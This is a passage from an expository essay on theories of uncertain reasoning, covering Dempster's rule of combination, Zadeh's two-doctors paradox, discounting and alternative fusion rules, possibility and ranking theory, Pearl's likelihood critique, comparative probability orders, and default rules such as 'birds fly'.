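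As Huber points out, each rule can reproduce the other's results with suitable numbers, and probability theory has a similar pair of rules, due to Jeffrey and Hartry Field. Shenoy's number is more useful for assessing a witness without knowing what the listener already thinks. But if the keeper repeats the statement, applying Shenoy's rule again adds another 3, as though a second keeper had spoken. With Spohn's rule, accepting the same statement again with firmness 3 changes nothing.

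Neither rule specifies how an experience determines its number. Spohn thinks this question lies outside the theory, which describes how a person's other beliefs should change once experience has directly changed some of them. Jeffrey's rule leaves the same question open, so the problem isn't specific to ranks. But a probability of 0.8 can come from a record of how often a witness has been right, and ranking theory has no equally familiar source for a firmness of 3.

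## Combining evidence from several sources

Shenoy's rule treats a keeper's repeated statement as if a second keeper had made it independently. Every method of combining sources has some version of this problem, because the same reports can justify different conclusions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) considers two sources that report probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for the same yes-or-no question. If each number holds in one of two equally likely situations, the right probability of yes is the average, 0.55. If both sources started from even odds and have independent evidence, their odds multiply and the probability is 0.63. If the numbers are the chances of two independent events, either of which would make the answer yes, the probability is 0.86.

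### Dempster's rule step by step

Dempster's rule is meant for independent evidence. It turns two mass functions, m₁ and m₂, into a third:

1. Pair every focal set of the first source with every focal set of the second, and find the overlap of each pair.
2. Multiply the two masses in each pair and give the product to the overlap.
3. Remove the products of pairs that do not overlap. Their total, K, is the conflict.
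4. Divide the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they sum to 1.

As a formula, for every set A that is not empty,

m(A) = (the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A) / (1 − K)

Suppose Betty, who is reliable with chance 0.9, says that a tree fell on Shafer's car. Sally, who is reliable with chance 0.8, may agree with her or contradict her.

| Betty | Sally | Product | If both say it fell | If Sally says it did not |
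|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.72 | Fell | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.18 | Fell | Fell |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.08 | Fell | Did not fall |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.02 | Either | Either |

If the two witnesses agree, the belief that the tree fell is 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.98. If they disagree, they cannot both be reliable, so the product for that case, 0.72, is the conflict. Dividing the other three products by 0.28 gives 0.64 to "fell", 0.29 to "did not fall" and 0.07 to the whole frame. In general, two witnesses with reliabilities s and t who agree produce a belief of 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t). If they disagree, the first witness's claim has a belief of s(1 − t)/(1 − st).

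The disagreement also lowers Betty's reliability from 0.9 to 0.64 and Sally's from 0.8 to 0.29. Oddly, agreement leaves both unchanged. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the tree, and thinks that unreliable witnesses are right half the time, would raise Betty's reliability to 0.94 on hearing Sally agree.

The order and grouping of the sources do not affect the result, so we can combine two witnesses' testimony now and add a third's later. The rule gives no answer if the conflict is 1, because it would then divide by 0.

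### What independence requires

Shafer justifies the rule with another story about codes. Someone draws two codes independently and uses one to encode a true message from Betty and the other a true message from Jane. The chance of each pair of codes is the product of their separate chances. When we decode the messages, some pairs of codes may produce contradictory statements. Both messages are true, so the sender cannot have used those pairs, and we condition on their exclusion in the ordinary way. The rule therefore multiplies because the codes are drawn independently, and rescales because we condition.

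For Shafer, independence requires that the background chances be independent and that nothing systematically bias the way the messages interact. If Betty knew the codes, for instance, she could choose a message that would decode into falsehoods under most of them.

Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, finds Dempster's original argument weaker than Shafer's story about coded messages. Dempster assumed that the sources were independent and then removed contradictory pairs of background answers, but anyone who knows that two answers exclude each other knows that the sources are not independent. Shafer's story avoids this objection because the codes are drawn independently before any message arrives. Wilson objects to the story because real evidence is often hard to compare with coded messages, and judging whether the codes would be independent may be just as hard.

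The conditions for Dempster's rule easily fail. Suppose two inspectors separately count the balls in Ellsberg's urn and report the same numbers, so each report gives mass 1/3 to {red} and 2/3 to {black, yellow}. Combining the reports by Dempster's rule lowers the belief in red from 1/3 to (1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5, even though they agree. The inspectors may have worked independently, but both reports give the chances for the same draw. Shafer accepts that the rule certainly does not apply if more than one of the belief functions rests on chances that help determine which answer is true.

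Sources can also share a prior probability. Suppose 1% of patients have an illness, and two doctors with independent test results each arrive at a probability of 0.1. Each result raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11, so together they should raise the odds by a factor of 121, which gives a probability of 0.55. If we treat the doctors' probabilities as belief functions, Dempster's rule gives about 0.01, because it counts the low base rate twice. For such reports, Tammet and colleagues recommend multiplying the doctors' odds and dividing once by the shared prior odds.

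### Wilson's four conditions

Wilson also offers a justification that does not need codes. To combine sources, we have to give a probability to each combination of background answers, such as "Betty is reliable and Sally is not". Two of Wilson's conditions are hard to dispute. A combination must get probability 0 if its answers lead to contradictory conclusions, and also if one of its answers already had probability 0. The other two are assumptions:

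- **(A)** If we rule out one of a source's background answers, it makes no difference whether we do this before or after combining.
- **(B)** If one source has two possible background answers, all the other sources are certain, and nothing conflicts, then combining leaves the probabilities of the two answers unchanged.

Wilson proves that Dempster's rule is the only one that meets all four conditions.

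Assumption (B) fails for the three prisoners. Once we rule out a pardon for Bob, the guard's answer is consistent with both remaining pardons, so (B) leaves Art's chance at 1/2. It should be 1/3 if the guard tosses a coin when he is free to choose which prisoner to name. (B) therefore fails when one background answer makes the report more likely than the other does. Wilson calls both assumptions fairly reasonable, but leaves open exactly when they hold.

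### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to the rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, and R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through it with the original numbers. Two doctors examine a patient. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Multiplying the masses gives:

- meningitis with concussion: 0.9801, impossible
- meningitis with tumour: 0.0099, impossible
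- tumour with concussion: 0.0099, impossible
- tumour with tumour: 0.0001

The conflict is 0.9999, so the belief in a tumour is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, but combining their opinions makes it certain. Dezert and Smarandache add in *DSmT* that this result hardly depends on the numbers. It would still be 1 if each doctor had given the tumour 0.1, or even 0.5.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer as Dempster's rule in this example. Suppose the three diseases are equally likely at first and we treat the doctors' numbers as likelihoods. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0 = 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99 = 0, and the tumour gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which becomes 1 after rescaling. This result is therefore not a reason to reject Dempster's rule in favour of Bayes' rule.

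The trouble arises because the first doctor assigns zero to concussion and the second assigns zero to meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left. If each doctor instead gives 0.001 to the other's diagnosis and 0.989 to their own, the combined values are 0.476 for meningitis, 0.476 for concussion and 0.048 for a tumour.

A change of 0.001 in the input can move the answer from 1 to 0.05, which is still uncomfortable. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) shows that the sensitivity of Dempster's rule to its inputs grows without limit as the conflict approaches 1. Each adjustment in training a neural network depends on such sensitivities, so the paper instead uses Yager's rule, whose sensitivity never exceeds 1.

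### Discounting the doctors

No doctor is infallible, and belief functions have a standard way to allow for this. If a source is reliable with chance r, we multiply all its masses by r and put the remaining 1 − r on the whole frame. This step, called discounting, treats the doctors like Betty. With r = 0.95, the first doctor's masses become 0.9405 for meningitis, 0.0095 for a tumour and 0.05 for the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives sensible results:

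| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| 99% | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 95% | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 80% | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.111 |

Rolf Haenni defended the rule in 2005 by discounting each doctor by 20%. Dezert and Smarandache ask why he did not choose 15% or 22%, but the exact figure matters little, since any reliability from 80% to 99% in the table leads to much the same opinion. They also argue that conflict does not prove unreliability. One professor may call a student very good and another very bad, and both may be right if one is judging mathematics and the other English. But the professors are then answering different questions, so it is a mistake to put their answers in one frame as exclusive alternatives.

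A better objection appears in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, which warns against discounting only after the rule has given an unwelcome answer. Discounting at that point would let us choose the discount to suit the conclusion we want. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) objects that the theory does not let us use the conflict between two experts to decide how far to discount them. This is only partly true. If we start with a reliability of 95% for each doctor, the conflict lowers both reliabilities to 49%. But the original 95% must come from somewhere else, such as a record of past diagnoses.

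### Other places to put the conflict

Many researchers have preferred to change the rule. The main proposals multiply masses in the same way and differ in what they do with the conflict. For Zadeh's doctors, without discounting, they give:

| Rule | Where the conflict goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Shared out by rescaling | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | The empty set | Empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
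| Yager | The whole frame | Whole frame 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | The union of the two conflicting sets | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
| Proportional redistribution | Back to the two conflicting sets, in proportion to their masses | Meningitis and concussion just under 0.5 each, tumour 0.0003 |

Dezert and Smarandache favour proportional redistribution, which is part of their own rival theory. All four alternatives avoid the conclusion that the patient certainly has a tumour, and the last two also keep the information that the patient probably has meningitis or concussion.

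The drawback becomes clear with a third source. Suppose Betty says the tree fell, Sally says it did not, and Ruth, who is as reliable as Betty, says it did. We combine two of these reports, keep only the result, and then add the third.

| Rule | Belief in "fell" if Sally speaks second | Belief in "fell" if Sally speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Smets | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Yager, or Dubois and Prade | 0.85 | 0.20 |
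| Proportional redistribution | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The testimony is the same in both columns, so a difference between 0.85 and 0.20 is very hard to defend. One can avoid this difference by storing all the products, including the conflicting ones, and redistributing the conflict only at the end. Yager's rule then gives 0.20 in either order, but 0.20 is a strange degree of belief when two witnesses with reliability 0.9 oppose one with reliability 0.8.

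Smets's rule gives the same result whatever order the sources are combined in, but it lets conflict accumulate. Dezert and Smarandache give an example with three sources in which all the mass ends up on the empty set and stays there whatever evidence comes later. Dempster's rule is undefined in the same example. Wilson replies to Smets that if the frame may omit the truth, we can add a world called "none of these" to it. Shafer agrees, and notes that no rescaling is necessary if the frame includes a world that none of the evidence counts against. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, defend Smets's rule on a different ground, the principle that we should not commit ourselves to more than the evidence requires.

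Another rule gives each product to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap. According to *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026), this "or" rule suits sources of which at least one is reliable. R Project uses it for the two doctors, because the first never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, and gets the same result as Dubois and Prade. But the "or" rule cannot strengthen a conclusion. When Betty and Sally both say that the tree fell, it gives a belief of only 0.72, which is lower than either witness would justify alone.

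In *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion*, Jøsang calls the search for a better treatment of conflict the tragedy of belief theory, because it has kept researchers on one problem for twenty years. Discounting seems to me the best repair, because it corrects the implausible assumption that both doctors are infallible and keeps a rule whose result does not depend on the order of the evidence.

### Combining possibilities and ranks

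We cannot use Dempster's rule unchanged in possibility theory, because combining two mass functions with nested focal sets may produce focal sets that are not nested. Betty's and Sally's testimonies each have nested focal sets, but when they disagree, "fell" and "did not fall" both receive mass. Instead, we take the minimum or product of each world's two possibilities, then divide by the largest result so that at least one world is fully possible. With ranks, we add each world's two ranks and subtract the smallest sum, which corresponds to using the product for possibilities.

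Suppose Zadeh's doctors state possibilities and exclude nothing absolutely.

| | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor's possibilities | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Second doctor's possibilities | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Product, rescaled | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| First doctor's ranks | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second doctor's ranks | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of ranks, minus 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

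Taking the minimum of the doctors' possibilities makes the tumour the only fully possible diagnosis, with necessity 0.9. This is close to Zadeh's result, even though neither doctor gave any diagnosis a possibility of zero. If we multiply the possibilities or add the ranks, we conclude that the patient has meningitis or concussion. But if each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a rank of 5 instead of 3, the sums would be 5 for meningitis, 4 for the tumour and 5 for concussion, and we would believe that the patient has a tumour.

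Possibility theory therefore does not remove the problem by itself. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) claims that it does, but the paper's numbers break the rules of the theory. For the first doctor, meningitis has a possibility and a necessity of 0.99, and a tumour has 0.01 for both. A claim with necessity above 0 must have possibility 1, so these values cannot come from possibility and necessity measures.

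Elsewhere, the paper gives the first doctor's diagnosis possibility 1 and says it combines the two doctors' opinions by taking the minimum. It reports possibilities of 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. But each doctor considers the other's diagnosis impossible, so the minimum is 0 for meningitis, 0 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. Rescaling turns the 0.01 into 1 and makes the tumour certain, which is the result the paper set out to avoid. The reported values are what the maximum would give. The maximum is a legitimate rule when at least one source is right, but like the "or" rule for belief functions, it cannot strengthen a conclusion on which the sources agree. The paper's advice to report the conflict and order more tests is sensible whichever theory one uses.

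### Counting the same evidence twice

If Betty says three times that the tree fell, and we treat each statement as a new source, Dempster's rule raises the belief from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. Multiplying possibilities and adding ranks also count repeated evidence more than once. Taking the minimum avoids this, because the minimum of a number and itself is that number. But it also means that exact agreement between two independent sources doesn't strengthen the result.

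Partial overlap is more common than plain repetition. Suppose Betty and Sally both heard about the tree from a neighbour who is reliable with chance 0.9, and each of them passes on what she hears correctly with chance 0.9. Each report then has a chance of 0.81 of resting on a sound chain. If we treated the two chains as independent, the belief that the tree fell would be 1 − 0.19² = 0.96. Tammet and colleagues describe a calculation that counts the shared link only once. If c₁ and c₂ are the chances of the two chains, and s is the chance of the part they share, then the chance that at least one chain is sound is

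c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s

In this example, the formula gives 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.6561/0.9 = 0.891. The belief cannot exceed 0.9, however many people repeat the neighbour's story. To apply the formula, we must know which links the chains share. Tammet and colleagues show that with three or more chains, knowing how much each pair overlaps is not enough.

If we know nothing about the overlap, we can still calculate limits. For the original Betty and Sally, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance that at least one is reliable is between 0.9 and 1. The cautious rule, which *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* lists among the methods for sources that are not distinct, keeps the stronger of two such reports and gives 0.9. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* more generally replaces the products in Dempster's rule with any joint masses that agree with what each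 source says separately. Such methods are safer than assuming independence, but they waste information if the sources are independent.

### Are likelihoods enough?

Pearl argues that much of this machinery is unnecessary. For any mass function m, let λ(w) be the total mass of the focal sets that contain the world w, which is the plausibility of w. His argument is short:

1. Suppose we combine m with an ordinary probability function P. Each world w overlaps exactly the focal sets that contain it, so before rescaling it gets P(w) × λ(w).
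2. Bayes' rule gives each world its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence, also before rescaling. With λ as the likelihood, the two results are identical.
3. When Dempster's rule combines two sources, it multiplies their values of λ for each world, apart from a constant factor.
4. So if the final belief is additive, we can replace each belief function by its λ and multiply.

For example, Betty's testimony that a tree fell on the car has λ = 1 for "fell" and 0.1 for "did not fall". If Sally agrees, her testimony has λ = 1 and 0.2. Together they favour "fell" by 1 to 0.02, or 50 to 1. If the prior probability that a tree fell on the car is 0.01, the odds that one did become 50 to 99, a probability of 0.34. Without the prior, the belief was 0.98.

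The λ values contain less information than the masses. Mass 1 on {meningitis, concussion} gives the same ratios between the λ values as mass 1/2 on each disease separately, although the belief in meningitis is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Pearl asks when anyone would use this difference, since it disappears once we combine the evidence with a probability function. But he sees a role for belief functions in collecting judgements. A person who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" wants to raise the listener's confidence in B. A belief function with mass 0.2 on B expresses this directly, and Pearl would convert it into a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.8.

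Shafer again answers that belief functions are for cases without convincing probabilities, and he sees no reason to make the final belief additive just to make decisions look tidier. This limits Pearl's conclusion but doesn't refute it. Someone who knows how often trees fall on cars should clearly use that knowledge, and then needs only the likelihoods. The structure of the masses disappears only when such knowledge is used, so Pearl's conclusion doesn't apply to someone who lacks it.

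The translation's ratio of 10 to 1 for Betty also assumes that an unreliable Betty would have said that the tree fell whether or not it had. If an unreliable Betty would have said so only half the time, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1.

### Wang's objection about chance

Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argues that the theory contradicts itself. Wang finds four assertions in Shafer's 1976 book:

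1. The chance of H is the proportion of favourable outcomes in the long run.
2. If we know the chance of H, it should be our degree of belief in H.
3. The weights of separate pieces of evidence add up.
4. Dempster's rule is the right way to combine evidence.

Weight is another scale for the strength of evidence. A single piece of evidence with weight w supports its conclusion to degree 1 − e^(−w), so adding weights is equivalent to using Dempster's rule. If the total weight in favour of H is w⁺ and the total weight against is w⁻, the rule gives

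Bel(H) = (e^(w⁺) − 1) / (e^(w⁺) + e^(w⁻) − 1)

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we let each toss support "heads" or "tails" to degree 0.1.

| Tosses | Heads | Belief in "heads" | Plausibility of "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Belief and plausibility both converge to 1 instead of 0.6. Wang shows that if the proportion of favourable outcomes converges, belief and plausibility normally converge to 0 or 1. They converge to 0.5 when the evidence on the two sides stays exactly balanced.

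The calculation is correct, but whether the result is wrong depends on H. If H is one fixed fact, such as that a tree fell, and 600 of 1,000 independent witnesses support it with equal strength, we should be practically certain of it. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If H is that the next toss will land heads, earlier tosses are evidence about the coin's bias, and we should not combine them as if they were testimony about the next toss. Jøsang draws a similar distinction and offers a separate rule for accumulating observations, which in effect adds counts. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it gives an expected probability of 601/1,002, or about 0.6.

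Wang considers the reply that the frame should contain the possible chances themselves, and objects that we would then need a finite list of them from the start. Needing such a list is inconvenient but not contradictory. The four assertions conflict if we apply them to the same H, so a defender has to give up the idea that repeatedly applying Dempster's rule to the outcomes leads to their chance. Wang agrees that this is more plausible than giving up the first or third assertion, but thinks it leaves only a loose connection between belief functions and probability.

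### The cost of computing the rule

Each new witness doubles the number of combinations of reliable and unreliable witnesses, so twenty witnesses give about a million combinations and forty give about a trillion. Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that applying Dempster's rule is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. No known method counts them efficiently in every case, so better programming is unlikely to remove the problem entirely.

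Evidence is much easier to combine when it is hierarchical, meaning that any two propositions it supports are either nested or mutually exclusive, as in a classification of diseases into types and subtypes. Shafer and Roger Logan found an efficient method for combining such evidence. *Using Hierarchies to Efficiently Combine Evidence with Dempster's Rule of Combination* shows that a computer can quickly check whether a body of evidence is hierarchical.

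Another method is random sampling, in which we repeatedly draw "reliable" or "unreliable" for every witness, discard the draws that lead to a contradiction, and count how often the rest imply the claim. Wilson recommended this method, but Shafer pointed out that it fails when there is a lot of conflict. For Betty and Sally's disagreement, 28% of the draws are usable, but for Zadeh's doctors only one in 10,000 is. Wilson thought such extreme conflict would mean the analysis was faulty. Shafer replied that some conflict is normal and that it grows as we add evidence, so even a sound analysis of a large problem may leave very few usable draws.

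The other methods need far less computation if we can list the worlds. Possibilities, ranks and Pearl's likelihoods all need only one operation per world for each new source, so combining forty witnesses' reports on whether a tree fell takes about 80 operations instead of a trillion.

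## Ordering claims and reasoning with rules that have exceptions

People can often tell which of two claims is more plausible without being able to say by how much. Anna may think her parcel is more likely to come on Tuesday than on Friday without having a number for either day. Some of these orderings could come from a probability function, but others could come only from a belief function or a possibility measure. The difference affects reasoning with rules such as "birds fly", because a person who accepts that rule finds a bird that flies more plausible than one that doesn't, possibly without having numbers for either.

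### Comparisons that fit a probability

De Finetti proposed five conditions for ordering propositions by plausibility, which Konek sets out in *Comparative Probabilities*. Four are simple. We can compare any two propositions, comparisons are transitive, nothing is less plausible than the impossible proposition, and the whole frame is more plausible than the impossible proposition. The remaining condition does the work of additivity:

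If C excludes both A and B, then A is at least as plausible as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as plausible as "B or C".

Suppose a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant thinks door 1 is more likely than door 2. The contestant must then think "door 1 or 3" is more likely than "door 2 or 3". Every probability function meets this condition, because adding the probability of door 3 to both sides preserves their order.

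De Finetti conjectured that any order that meets all five conditions agrees with some probability function. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959 with an order on the subsets of five worlds. We can build an order of their kind from a bag of 41 lettered balls:

| Letter | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

Someone will draw one ball, and we rank every proposition about its letter by the number of balls that would make it true. "b or e" has 22 balls, "a, c or d" has 19, and no other proposition has between 19 and 22. If we swap these two neighbours and leave the rest of the order alone, comparisons are still transitive. De Finetti's condition about C also still holds, because the two propositions share no letters and together use all five, so no letter can be added to both or removed from both.

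But no probability function agrees with the new order, which still contains these three comparisons:

- "d" is more plausible than "a or c" (10 balls against 9).
- "b or c" is more plausible than "a or d" (13 against 12).
- "a or e" is more plausible than "c or d" (18 against 17).

We can write each comparison as an inequality between sums of probabilities and add the three together. After we cancel the shared terms, P(b) + P(e) must be greater than P(a) + P(c) + P(d), but the new order ranks the two corresponding propositions the other way round.

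The logician Dana Scott supplied a condition in 1964 that closes the gap. Take two lists of propositions, equally long, that are certain to contain the same number of truths. If every proposition on one list is at least as plausible as its counterpart on the other, then each pair must be equally plausible. The order on the lettered balls fails this test:

| More plausible | Less plausible |
|---|---|
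| d | a or c |
| b or c | a or d |
| a or e | c or d |
| a, c or d | b or e |

Each column contains two true propositions if the ball is a, c or d, and one if it is b or e. Yet every proposition on the left ranks above the one beside it.

Someone who bets by this order would pay a little to exchange a bet on "a or c" for the same bet on "d", and likewise for the other three rows. After the four exchanges, their bets would pay exactly the same in total as before, and they would have less money. As Konek explains, Scott's proof treats each comparison as a gamble of this kind. If the acceptable gambles never coincide with unacceptable ones, a plane separates the two groups, and the position of the plane gives the probabilities.

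Scott's condition will persuade people who already accept the Dutch book argument. To others it is less obvious than de Finetti's conditions, because it covers lists of any length and because counting the true claims in a list is quite close to adding probabilities.

Comparisons alone can't show that a person has additive degrees of belief, because an order that fits a probability function can also fit a non-additive belief function. Wong, Yao and Lingras (2013), in *Compatibility of Quantitative and Qualitative Representations of Belief*, give the example of a frame with two worlds, of which the second is more plausible. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 fit this order, but so do beliefs of 0.2 and 0.5. Wong, Yao and Lingras also prove that every order that meets de Finetti's five conditions agrees with some belief function. Their construction starts with the least plausible propositions and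 works up the order, giving each level a number high enough to avoid negative masses. The swapped order on the lettered balls therefore fits a belief function. It fits no probability function, so comparisons can rule out additive degrees of belief.

### Orders from belief functions and possibilities

For belief functions in general, Wong and colleagues replace de Finetti's condition about C with two weaker ones:

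- A proposition is at least as plausible as any part of it.
- If B is a part of A, A is more plausible than B, and C excludes A, then "A or C" is more plausible than "B or C".

An order comes from some belief function exactly when it meets these conditions, is transitive, makes any two propositions comparable, and ranks the whole frame above the impossible proposition. The condition about C holds because, if A has more belief than its part B, some set with positive mass lies inside A but not inside B. That set also lies inside "A or C" but not inside "B or C".

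When B is not a part of A, adding C to both can reverse their order. In Ellsberg's urn, red has belief 1/3 and black has belief 0. Adding yellow to both leaves "red or yellow" at 1/3 but raises "black or yellow" to 2/3. Many people's bets follow the same pattern.

A family of probabilities avoids the reversal by leaving red and black unranked. Some compositions of the urn make red likelier and others make black likelier, and this remains true after we add yellow to both sides. Konek thinks people often have no opinion about which of two claims is more plausible, such as one about the future price of copper and another about nickel. An order derived from a single probability function, belief function or possibility measure can't express this lack of opinion, because it compares every pair of claims.

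Özgün and Pinto Prieto, in *A Qualitative Logic for Uncertain Evidence and Belief Comparison*, rank beliefs separately from the evidence behind them. In their example, a health institution has very certain evidence that food P is beneficial, equally certain evidence that it is harmful, and less certain evidence that food Q is beneficial. Suppose the certainties are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 0.47 that P is beneficial and 0.6 that Q is, so the belief in Q's benefit is stronger even though the evidence for P's benefit is more certain.

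One method compares the evidence itself, using the weakest and the strongest item in favour of each claim. Awkwardly, an extra study in favour of a claim can lower its rank. For example, a claim with one supporting study of certainty 0.7 ranks above a claim with two supporting studies of certainty 0.7 and 0.3.

Possibility orders obey a simpler condition, which David Lewis used in his work on counterfactuals in 1973 and Didier Dubois related to possibility measures in 1986. If A is at least as plausible as B, then "A or C" is at least as plausible as "B or C", whether or not C excludes them. The max rule follows in two steps:

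1. B is at least as plausible as the impossible proposition. Add A to both, and "A or B" is at least as plausible as A.
2. Suppose A is at least as plausible as B. Add A to both, and A is at least as plausible as "A or B".

So "A or B" ties with the more plausible of the two.

The condition preserves "at least as plausible" but not "more plausible". Anna gives Tuesday possibility 1 and Friday 0.2, so "Tuesday or Friday" has possibility 1 and ties with "Tuesday", even though it also includes Friday. She should clearly prefer winning a prize if the parcel comes on Tuesday or Friday to winning the same prize only if it comes on Tuesday, but the order of possibilities doesn't rank the first event above the second.

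One repair is to ignore the worlds that two propositions share and compare the most possible remaining world of each. "Tuesday or Friday" then beats "Tuesday", because Friday has some possibility and "Tuesday" has no worlds left. This also restores de Finetti's condition about C, but ties are no longer transitive. Tuesday and Wednesday have possibility 1 and Thursday has 0.7, so "Tuesday" ties with both "Wednesday" and "Wednesday or Thursday". But "Wednesday or Thursday" beats "Wednesday", because Thursday is the only world left to compare.

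### Rules coded as masses

Suppose we want to record that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* (Dubois and Prade, 1994) describes the trouble this causes in classical logic. If we leave out the exceptions, every penguin produces a contradiction. If we write "birds that are not penguins fly", we can't conclude that Tweety flies when we know only that Tweety is a bird. We would like to draw that conclusion, and to withdraw it if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

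Builders of expert systems based on belief functions usually coded "if A then B" as a mass on "not-A or B" and put the remaining mass on the whole frame. Pearl grants that this has some merit. If we learn A, the belief in B equals the mass of the rule, as it should. If we have all the probabilities in a causal network, coding them this way and combining them by Dempster's rule gives back the original probabilities, but problems arise when some of them are missing.

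In the penguin example, the rule that penguins are birds is certain, and the other two have masses slightly below 1. We learn that Tweety is a penguin, so both rules about flying apply. They conflict, and Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales:

| Mass of "penguins don't fly" | Mass of "birds fly" | Belief that Tweety flies | Belief that Tweety doesn't fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
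| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The last row would fit a country with 100,000 birds, 100 of them penguins, where 99 of the penguins are flightless and all the other birds fly. Only one penguin in a hundred flies, but the belief that Tweety flies is 0.91. Pearl points out that the rule "penguins are birds" does not affect the result once we know that Tweety is both. We would get the same numbers if the rule were "birds are penguins" instead.

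Pearl's simplest example has no conflict at all:

- If A then B, with strength 0.9.
- If not-A then B, with strength 0.7.

We should surely believe B to degree at least 0.7, whether or not A is true. But the coding puts 0.9 on "not-A or B" and 0.7 on "A or B", and these sets overlap in exactly B, so the belief in B is only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Adding detail lowers the belief further. Pearl asks whether a man who is either Muslim or Jewish avoids pork, and uses invented strengths of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two groups. If we divide the second group into four branches with strengths of 0.999, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the belief drops from 0.63 to 0.06.

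With this coding, rules also chain together and apply in reverse when they shouldn't. A sprinkler makes the ground wet, and wet ground suggests rain. If these rules have strengths 0.9 and 0.8, seeing the sprinkler on gives a belief of 0.72 that it rained. In a world of 90 flying birds, 8 sick birds that can't fly and 2 stones, about 92% of the birds fly. If we code this as a rule and learn that something can't fly, we get a belief of 0.92 that it isn't a bird, although eight of the ten flightless things are birds.

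If the rule "if A, then B" is read as "not-A or B", it is true whenever A is false. If 1% of birds are penguins, "it is not a penguin, or it flies" has a probability of at least 0.99 even if no penguin flies. Dubois and Prade think a rule means something closer to a conditional probability: if A is all we know about a thing, we may tentatively conclude B.

Belief functions can't express this directly without a probability for A. Suppose P(B | A) = 0.9 and P(B | not-A) = 0.7, and P(A) may be anything from 0 to 1. Each of the four worlds then has a lower probability of 0, so none has any mass. The lower probabilities are 0.7 for B, 0.1 for not-B, 0.3 for "A and B are both true or both false" and 0.1 for "exactly one is true". Each of these claims covers two worlds, and since single worlds have no mass, its mass would have to equal its lower probability. These four masses would add up to 1.2,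 but the masses of a belief function must add up to 1.

### Replies to Pearl

Deutsch-McLeish (2013), in *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule*, rightly objects that the rules about birds and penguins are not independent evidence, so Dempster's rule does not apply to them. Deutsch-McLeish instead uses a finer frame of flying penguins, flightless penguins, other flying birds and other flightless birds. "Birds fly" puts its mass on the two kinds that fly, and "penguins don't fly" puts its mass on everything except flying penguins.

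With masses of 0.999 and 0.99, the combined belief that a bird flies is 0.999, and the plausibility that it is a flying penguin is 0.01. These numbers seem sensible for a bird of unknown kind. If we then learn that the bird is a penguin, Dempster conditioning removes most of the mass. The remaining mass supports "flies" over "doesn't fly" by about ten to one, so the belief that the penguin flies is 0.91 again.

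Matthew Ginsberg proposed adding a separate instruction never to apply a rule to a class when another rule covers a narrower class, which handles the penguin example. Pearl replies that a theory that needs such additions is not an adequate account of reasoning from evidence, and that we don't know in advance where they will be needed.

Shafer uses belief functions to weigh separate items of evidence, such as Betty's report about the tree, and this suggests a more modest defence that restricts their scope. "Birds fly" is general knowledge about a class, not testimony about Tweety, so on this view Dempster's rule shouldn't be applied to it. I find this the best of the replies, but it rules out cases where belief functions looked useful. Pearl observes that experts often feel sure how regularly a disease causes a symptom but have no idea how common the disease is, and someone might have hoped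 to use belief functions instead of probabilities in such cases.

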